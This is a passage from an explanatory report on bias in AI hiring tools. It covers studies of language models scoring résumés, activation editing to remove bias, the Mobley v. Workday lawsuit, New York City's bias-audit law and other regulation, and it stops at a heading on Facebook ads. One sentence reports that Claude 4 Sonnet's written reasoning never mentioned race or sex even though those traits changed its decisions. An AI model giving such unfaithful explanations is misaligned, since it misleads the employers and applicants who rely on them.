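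Many researchers suspect that some models favor Black and female names because of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Developers use human feedback at this stage partly to stop models from giving prejudiced answers, and An and colleagues suggest in VoxDev that this may have overcompensated for some biases. Gao and colleagues found that models favoring Black names also tended to favor female names, which would make sense if the same training had caused both preferences.

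This explanation is plausible but unproven. Gao and colleagues describe a change between generations of models, but their older generation consists of one model. An and colleagues had also already found that GPT-3.5 favored women in its scores. A better test would audit the same model before and after its safety training. Commenters on *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a post about Karvonen and Marks's study, suggested another possible explanation, that educated people who write online lean left and a model trained to write like them may reproduce some of their views without any deliberate correction.

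Company details clearly affected the results of Karvonen and Marks's experiments, but the researchers could not establish why. They suspected the phrases about diversity in Meta's description of itself, but removing them left the bias about the same. Their main results also come from requests that warned against discrimination, and those warnings may have pushed the models toward Black and female candidates. Context had less effect in An and colleagues' study, where the results held after the researchers added a full job advertisement, with or without a statement about equal opportunity.

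The order of candidates can bias a model that chooses from a list. Suppose a model picks whoever comes first 60% of the time and ignores names. An audit that always listed the woman first would show a 60–40 preference for women. Running each pair in both orders removes the problem. But order can't explain the disagreement among the main studies, because their models assessed each résumé separately.

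The other candidates on a list can also affect how a model judges an applicant. Valkanova (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested for the attraction effect, a bias known from research on people. If one applicant has more experience and another has better education, adding a third who resembles the first but is slightly worse in every way can make the first look more attractive. Keita and colleagues report that models acting as recruiters showed this effect and that gender amplified it.

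### Do the models mirror society?

Algorithmic bias can reflect society only if the program disadvantages a group that was already worse off in the data or population behind it. GPT-3.5's preference for White names in yes-or-no decisions meets this condition and is about as large as the one the field experiment found among human employers. The higher salary estimates for men also meet it. A preference for women or Black applicants does not, because those groups have historically faced discrimination in hiring.

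Even the 2024 results only partly fit the explanation that the embedding models copied the existing workforce. Such models should have favored men most strongly in male-dominated jobs, but the few occupations in which a model preferred female names included engineering, where women held 15% of jobs. Wilson and Caliskan concluded that the models treated White men as a general default and had not learned who does which job.

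Developers' choices may still be responsible for the newer biases, and those choices probably reflect a concern about past discrimination. In that loose sense, society remains the cause. But an employer can't use the history of discrimination to predict whom a model will disadvantage, and the same model may favor women in one task and men in another.

### Do human reviewers correct the bias?

Employers often respond to worries about biased software by promising that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 Americans recruited online. Participants had four minutes per job to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. All the candidates had male names.

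In most rounds participants also saw recommendations, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had set how strongly these favored one group. The moderate level matched the racial bias they had measured in three real embedding models. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, the results were:

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favoring White candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
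|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% |
| Extremely pro-White | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extremely against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the software's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted its extreme bias only a little. Even those who rated its recommendations as poor often followed the ones that favored non-White candidates for high-status jobs.

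Participants in the experiment had little reason to reject the software's recommendation, because the four main candidates were about equally good. Professional recruiters might object more often if the software passed over a clearly better applicant. But recruiters also choose between similar candidates under time pressure, and a reviewer who looks at one group of five is unlikely to notice a pattern that appears only across hundreds of decisions.

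Some participants took an implicit association test first, which measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status. They were then up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

A reviewer may also see only a model's summary of each résumé. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analyzed nearly a million summaries by four models. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly, mainly in the most extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this made outcomes unstable in both directions but did not consistently harm one group. An ordinary fairness audit could miss this because it compares group averages.

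### Removing names and adding warnings

The simplest remedy is to delete names before giving the résumés to the model. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this is enough by adding membership in a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The open models favored candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Race may not fully explain the gap, since colleges also differ in prestige, but the gap shrank sharply when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race.

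In Keita and colleagues' follow-up, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the pay gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect, so deleting them would have left the rest of the gap. Anonymizing also has to cover every applicant, because mixing named and anonymized résumés could create a new disparity. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names and found that some models scored named candidates lower and others scored them higher.

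A second remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. All the gaps they found in realistic settings appeared despite these instructions, and they reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company and instruction.

Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't reveal the problem either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, only skills and experience.

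### Editing the model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to ideas, including a person's race or sex.

To find the pattern for race, the researchers ran the model on short invented scenarios about people with White or Black identities and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction, u. They then measured how far each group's average lay along that direction and took the midpoint, b. When the model later screened a résumé, they adjusted every activation v like this:

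v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The term v · u is the activation's position along the race direction. Suppose the White average is at 4 and the Black average is at 10, so the midpoint is 7. Activations at 9 and 5 would both move to 7. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did this for race and sex at every layer of the model.

In four open models, the edit cut gaps of up to 11 points to below 2.5, and usually below 1. It also worked when an applicant's college was the only clue to their race, although the researchers had derived the direction from explicit information about people's identities. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%.

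On a standard test of general knowledge, two models scored less than half a percentage point lower with the method applied, but the two versions of Gemma 3 scored 1.1 and 3.7 points lower. An earlier attempt by other researchers, on smaller models, removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the request changed. Karvonen and Marks's method needs access to a model's activations, so an employer who uses a commercial model over the internet would depend on the developer to apply it. They did not compare it with retraining the model on fair decisions, which might work just as well.

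### Barcelona's employment agency

All these experiments use artificial decisions. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits a working recruitment process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. When an employer sends the agency a vacancy, an analyst chooses search terms and filters, runs a search on a commercial platform called TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the results. The platform's ranking method is secret, and nothing in the audit shows that it used a language model.

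The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. Overall, women and men did about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But women were less likely to reach the shortlist for better-paid and full-time jobs:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
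|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

An audit of the overall hiring figures alone would have missed these gaps. It would also have missed that the data included no one aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce. They may never have registered, the searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

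The agency had no records of candidates' skills or experience for the audit, so qualifications could explain some of the gaps. The same person can appear in many pairings, which makes the sample less informative than one of the same size without repeats. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates directly by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters they used. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not separate the effects of the software, the analysts and the pool of candidates.

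The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, partly because the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%, and gaps shrink when fewer men and women are shortlisted. With equal numbers of women and men, though, these figures imply that women's rate rose from roughly 69% of men's to 87%. The audit found no record of a change to the software or the agency's procedures that would explain the improvement.

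## The lawsuit against Workday over rejected applicants

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use recruiting software from Workday, a California firm, and says that all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. *Mobley v. Workday* has become the main American test of whether a company that sells hiring software is liable if the software discriminates. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. The rulings so far concern which laws apply and whether applicants can sue together, and they mostly assume that the applicants' allegations are true.

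### Mobley's allegations

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. His résumé lists Morehouse and his 1995 graduation, which are strong clues to his race and age. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out his complaint in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). While he was a contractor at Hewlett Packard, he applied there for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing, and the company rejected him the next month. He applied to Unum at 12:55 one morning and had a rejection by 1:50. He also alleges that some employers made applicants take personality tests on which people with depression are likely to do worse.

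A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of bias than they may seem. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. If people with a 7.6% chance of an offer per application each applied to 100 jobs, about one in 2,700 would be rejected every time. If their chance were 2%, perhaps because the jobs were popular, about 13% would be. With so many applicants, thousands of people could have a record like Mobley's even if the software were fair.

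The rejection at 1:50 a.m. was probably automatic, but it did not necessarily involve AI. An employer can set ordinary software to reject everyone who answers no to a question about a required licence.

### Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch

The applicants now challenge three features, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes from Workday's court filings:

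- Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting. It reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or marks it as pending or impossible to score.
- Spotlight measures how well an application matches the employer's requirements for an opening.
- Fetch searches people who applied in the past and shows recruiters those who might suit a new opening.

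The applicants say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so the software may learn to prefer people who resemble current staff. Workday denies training on that information. If the applicants are right, the software could reproduce past hiring decisions, much as Amazon's résumé tool may have done. Even a feature that only compares a résumé with a job posting could cause a disparity, for instance if it failed to recognize the terms older applicants used for the same skills. Nobody has shown publicly that this happens.

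### When a software company counts as an employer

Workday first argued that federal employment discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not companies that sell software. Lin rejected this argument in July 2024. The main federal laws on job discrimination by race, sex, age and disability all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers hand it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

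Most software companies would not meet this test. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not responsible, because its product played no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's software participated in hiring decisions by rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they did not intend to discriminate. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable. This is a good argument for holding vendors liable, but it doesn't show that Workday's customers let the software decide anything.

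Workday won on two other points. Lin ruled that it was not an employment agency, because Mobley found the jobs himself and Workday only screened him afterwards. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because a company can know its product harms a group without intending the harm. That left the disparate impact claim, which does not require proof of intent. Lin found it plausible, partly because of the number and timing of the rejections and partly because the complaint cited research on biased algorithms and Amazon's abandoned tool.

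### The age collective

On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed for the time being as a collective action. People join a collective by signing up, whereas a class action can cover everyone who fits its definition without any action on their part. The collective was open to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), a person meets that description if three things are true:

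1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in those years, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". The applicants' lawyers planned to advertise on Facebook, LinkedIn, Google and other sites, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). People had until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did.

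Workday also pointed out that Mobley and four others who had joined him were not qualified for every job they sought, and that they received some interviews or offers through Workday. Lin did not see this as an obstacle at that stage, because she considered the alleged injury to be having to compete on unequal terms, which can happen to someone who would not have got the job anyway. Qualifications could still matter later, when the court decides who is owed money.

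The age claim has a separate legal weakness. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only employees, not job applicants, can sue over disparate impact under the age discrimination law. Lin has disagreed, most recently in March 2026, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could therefore still throw out the claim after years of work on it.

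### The June 2026 ruling on disability and California law

By 2026 three more named plaintiffs had joined the suit, which now also alleged sex discrimination and violations of California's employment discrimination law. Workday argued that the state law could not protect people who lived and applied for jobs outside California. On 22 June Lin ruled that it could, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from its California headquarters.

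Lin also found that Workday's liability under California law does not depend on whether its customers are liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. A vendor is liable for its own part in the hiring process. Applicants therefore might not have to prove a separate case against each employer, which would help them considerably in a dispute involving hundreds of employers.

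In the disability ruling, Lin let a claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, go ahead. Hughes alleges that the software can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. A gap in someone's work history could plausibly serve as a proxy for poor health, but people also stop work to raise children or because they lose a job. Hughes would therefore need evidence that the software marks down applicants with gaps and that this hurts disabled applicants in particular.

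Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. Workday called the remaining claims false. The company said its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The plaintiffs cannot check this against the test results because, according to Law360, a judge had ruled three weeks earlier that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data.

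### A common tool or thousands of separate decisions?

On 14 September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November, along with a motion to break up the age collective. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants would have to sue individually, and few could afford to do that over a job they might not have got.

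The applicants' best argument is that they all faced the same system. Whether Workday's AI gives lower scores to people over 40 doesn't depend on any one person's résumé. Lin accepted this reasoning in 2025, when she wrote that the members' claims "rise and fall together". She added that a common policy can be discriminatory overall even if its effect varies between employers.

Workday answers that there is no single system. Two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. Recruiters at each employer then decide whom to reject. This matters for the statistics as well as the law, because adding up results from different employers can create a disparity that exists at none of them. Suppose a feature rates these applicants as good matches:

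| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Employer B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Both together | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |

Each employer's software treats the age groups the same. Yet the combined impact ratio for older applicants is 26/44, or 0.59, because more of them applied to the employer with the stricter standard. A statistician can avoid this problem by comparing applicants for the same job and then averaging the gaps across jobs. Workday's objection is a good reason to reject statistics that simply combine applicants across employers, but it doesn't show that a common effect would be impossible to measure.

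The lack of data is a more serious problem for the applicants. Workday says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could be used instead, and Workday had confirmed that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agreed. So the necessary records may exist, but by Workday's account, nobody has yet used them to show a disparity by age.

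Workday also compared the employers named in the applicants' declarations. Of about 600, 112 had switched on one of the challenged features, and applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the rest. This weakens any inference from rejections alone that the features were to blame. The features could still be harmful, since most applications fail everywhere and a few people's experiences would not reveal a drop in success rates from, say, 8% to 6%. Most applicants may also have encountered one of the features. If 18% of employers use one, someone who applies to ten employers at random has an 86% chance of reaching at least one that does.

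### The federal retreat

The federal government originally supported Mobley. In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief arguing that the law covered Workday, as JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) describes. But in April 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September the EEOC gave its staff until the end of the month to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact, according to an internal memo that the Associated Press obtained.

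An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. But they lose an investigator that can demand a company's records before anyone goes to court. A private plaintiff usually has to persuade a judge that the claim is plausible before seeing any internal data, and many applicants don't know that software scored them. Mobley's case will be four years old by the March hearing.

In January 2026, Judge Lin criticized the lawyers for the plaintiff, Mobley, for seeking a six-month extension a week before a deadline. She wrote in an order published by Justia that their conduct raised "serious questions" about whether they could adequately represent the class. The lawyers denied that they had delayed unreasonably and said they were in talks with the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a large organization for older Americans, about joining the case.

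In January 2026, other applicants sued Eightfold AI, another hiring platform, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which may not require them to prove a disparity. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* reports that they accuse Eightfold of compiling what amount to credit reports on them and using these to rank them.

Some states and cities have their own rules on AI in hiring. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software, and since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. California's law may matter most to Mobley. If the Supreme Court adopted the Justice Department's view that federal law reaches only practices that suggest intentional discrimination, his federal race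 claim would probably fail, but the claims under state law could continue.

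## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

The applicants suing Workday have struggled for years to get data on how its software treats different groups. New York City has tried to make employers publish such data without anyone having to sue. Its Local Law 144, passed in December 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, forbids employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

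### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city agency that enforces it defined that phrase narrowly in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A score, ranking or recommendation counts only if the employer does one of three things:

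- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgment

An employer that weighs a résumé score and a recruiter's opinion equally is therefore exempt, but its decisions could still be biased. In the 2025 experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, people made the final choice but reproduced the software's moderate racial bias almost exactly.

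For the law to apply, a computer must also have chosen at least some of the details the software considers, or their weights. A program like the one at St George's might not be covered, because Geoffrey Franglen adjusted its scoring himself.

### Audits, notices and fines

The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The audit does not have to include figures on age or disability, the two traits at issue in much of *Mobley v. Workday*.

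Applicants who live in the city must receive notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool, but a general notice on the company's jobs page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates the rule when it describes a right to "opt out" by making such a request.

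Mills reports that the fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and that each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000.

### A worked audit

Suppose software screens 1,000 applicants for an employer. Of these, 800 have stated their sex and race, and for simplicity all 800 are Black or White. The audit table would look like this:

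| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 195 | 48.8% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 170 | 42.5% | 0.87 |
| White | 600 | 285 | 47.5% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 80 | 40.0% | 0.84 |
| White men | 300 | 150 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 135 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35.0% | 0.70 |

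*Sex or race unknown: 200 applicants, not included above.*

Women as a whole and Black applicants as a whole satisfy the four-fifths rule, but Black women do not. The audit shows this only because the city requires figures for combinations of sex and race. If the software ignored both traits, a gap as large as the one between Black women and White men would occur by chance about one time in 100. The city does not require auditors to calculate this probability.

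Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 40/60, or 0.67.

This method can miss a serious disparity if the employer looks only at the best scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 4/16, or 0.25. The method can also exaggerate a trivial difference. If every man scores 71 and every woman 69, all the men and none of the women are above the median, so the ratio is zero, but an employer that interviews everyone with at least 60 points would interview them all.

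### Small groups and missing data

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. If the software in the example had also assessed 12 Native American applicants and selected three, their ratio compared with White applicants would be 0.53. One more selection would raise it to 0.70. The city lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, however, a group below that threshold could include almost 2,000 people.

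Including the 200 applicants of unknown sex or race could also change the result. If they were 100 men and 100 women, and the software selected 60 of the men and 20 of the women, adding them to the table would lower the ratio for women from 0.87 to 0.75. The employer has to publish how many such applicants there were, but not how many the software selected.

The city sets no minimum ratio. Its sample table for a tool that scores "culture fit" includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, calculated from 12 people. An employer that published this table would have met the audit requirement and could keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the ratio in a discrimination claim.

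### Pooled data can hide bias

An audit can combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. This makes the sample larger, but a disparity at one employer can disappear in the total. Suppose a tool produces these results:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
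|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Finance jobs | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

(An audit would always put the most-selected group at 1, so the warehouse row would show a ratio of 0.83 for White applicants.)

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used tools from one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random people in its own database. The model then recommended applicants who played like those employees.

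The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions together | Impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
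| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The pooled ratios would look reassuring in an audit, and pymetrics' own researchers had reported a similar result. But Black applicants sent about 26% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black people. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, described the pattern as roughly like that of a tool that favors a group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs.

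This is strong evidence that pooling can hide disparities, because it comes from real screening decisions, but it also has gaps. Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, and the percentages in the last column cover only positions with enough data. The study did not measure whether the games predict job performance. It also cannot show whether the models learned a bias from the employers' existing workforces, although the way the models were trained could have allowed this. The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

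An audit table also can't show whether the same people are rejected everywhere, because it counts applications rather than applicants. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than expected if the decisions were independent.

### Few employers published audits

Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for audits from 391 employers and found that only 5%, or around 20, had posted one. According to Galdón-Clavell, 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8.

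The researchers called the result "null compliance". An employer without a posted audit may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such software or have decided that its software doesn't meet the definition, and outsiders can't tell which. Galdón-Clavell calls all 391 "covered employers", but no one could know that from their websites.

The same problem makes the 96% figure hard to interpret. An employer that gets a bad result can stop using the tool, give its scores less weight so that the law no longer applies, or withhold the audit and risk a fine. The published audits therefore probably show better results than average.

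Auditors also have trouble getting data from employers and vendors, according to people working under the law whom Groves and colleagues interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024). The interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can also leave out data from particular periods, as long as the choice is public. Galdón-Clavell reports that Gerchick and colleagues (2025) examined 116 published audits and called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

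### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office checks how well public agencies work, published an audit that judged the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

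The department reviewed 32 companies that published audits and found one problem. The comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and methods. These violations are not proven, and one company may account for several. Even so, the difference suggests that the department's checks were weak. The department did not use its formal procedure for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

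In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the department's commissioner at the time had told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that. She also said it had received few complaints. This is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, because applicants rarely know how software scored them, and most of the comptroller's test complaints were misdirected.

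In its reply to the comptroller, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process to find violations without a complaint. It also did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the comptroller had found. As long as the department mostly waits for complaints, an employer that never posts an audit or a notice has little chance of being caught.

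Enforcement may become stricter under Sam Levine, who took over the department in 2026 after running consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that its early priorities include algorithmic decisions. Levine has emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, but it is not yet clear how much of this effort will go into bias audits. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but leaves the rules for other employers unchanged.

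### The case for publication

Supporters of Local Law 144 reply that even imperfect audits create a public record and a market for auditing. They have some evidence for both. Because employers had to publish their results, Gerchick and colleagues could criticize 116 audits, and the comptroller could find problems the city had missed. Before the law, an outsider would usually have needed a vendor's cooperation or a court order to see any figures.

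Companies have also begun to sell services that help employers comply. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by two employees of the auditing firm Eticas, describes software that automates the required tests. Timko and Schmidt's firm also advises employers on audits. This market can produce better methods and more experienced auditors, but it can also reward auditors who do the minimum, since the companies under review choose whom to hire. Stricter rules on data and methods would reduce that risk. Requiring separate results for each employer and type of job would also reduce it, but would leave smaller samples.

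### Other laws on hiring software

Connecticut's SB 5 drew on New York's law but left out the audits. From 1 October 2027, employers must tell applicants and employees a tool's name and purpose, what personal data it analyzes and where the data comes from (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). The law applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so an employer could not escape it just by giving another criterion equal weight. Legislators dropped an earlier proposal to require employers to explain the main reasons for an adverse decision.

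Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has also banned using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. Courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to run tests even though the law does not require them.

Since January 2026, an Illinois employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The law, HB 3773, also forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups and requires employers to tell workers when they use AI for employment decisions. Cunningham and Witt report that the state had postponed its detailed rules as of June 2026, so the required contents of the notice remain unsettled.

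A low impact ratio could therefore matter more in Illinois than in New York City, where the employer only has to publish it. Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects also gives applicants a state-law claim while the federal government retreats from disparate impact. But applicants still have to discover the disparity, and Illinois does not require employers to publish audit tables.

California also applies its existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems. Its civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from these systems for four years and treat anti-bias testing as relevant evidence in a dispute. These records could give future applicants the kind of data whose absence has hampered the case against Workday. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes employers' obligations there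 as increasingly complex.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It mainly required companies that develop or use high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by those systems. Mills reports that a new act, SB 26-189, superseded it in May 2026, but does not make clear how much of the original law survives.

The European Union's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk. Developers must manage risks before they sell a system, make human oversight possible and monitor the system's performance throughout its life. Continuous monitoring could catch problems that a yearly audit misses, such as a disparity that appears when the mix of applicants changes. The EU has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, though, so regulators will have to judge disparities without a fixed numerical threshold.

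Employers and developers will not have to meet these duties until 2 December 2027, because the EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline for high-risk systems. Galdón-Clavell points out that monitoring will also be difficult in practice, because the Act makes developers responsible for it while employers hold much of the data on who applied and who was shortlisted.

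## Experiments on who sees job and housing ads on Facebook

Audits like those New York City requires leave out people who never saw the job advertised. On Facebook, the advertiser chooses who may see an ad (ad targeting), and the platform then chooses which of those people see it (ad delivery).

Early criticism of Facebook concerned targeting. In 2016 ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude users with particular "ethnic affinities" from housing ads. In March 2019, after settling several lawsuits, the company stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or ZIP code. But an employer who targets men and women equally can still reach an audience that is 90% male, because Facebook decides which of the targeted users see the ad.

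### How the ad auction works

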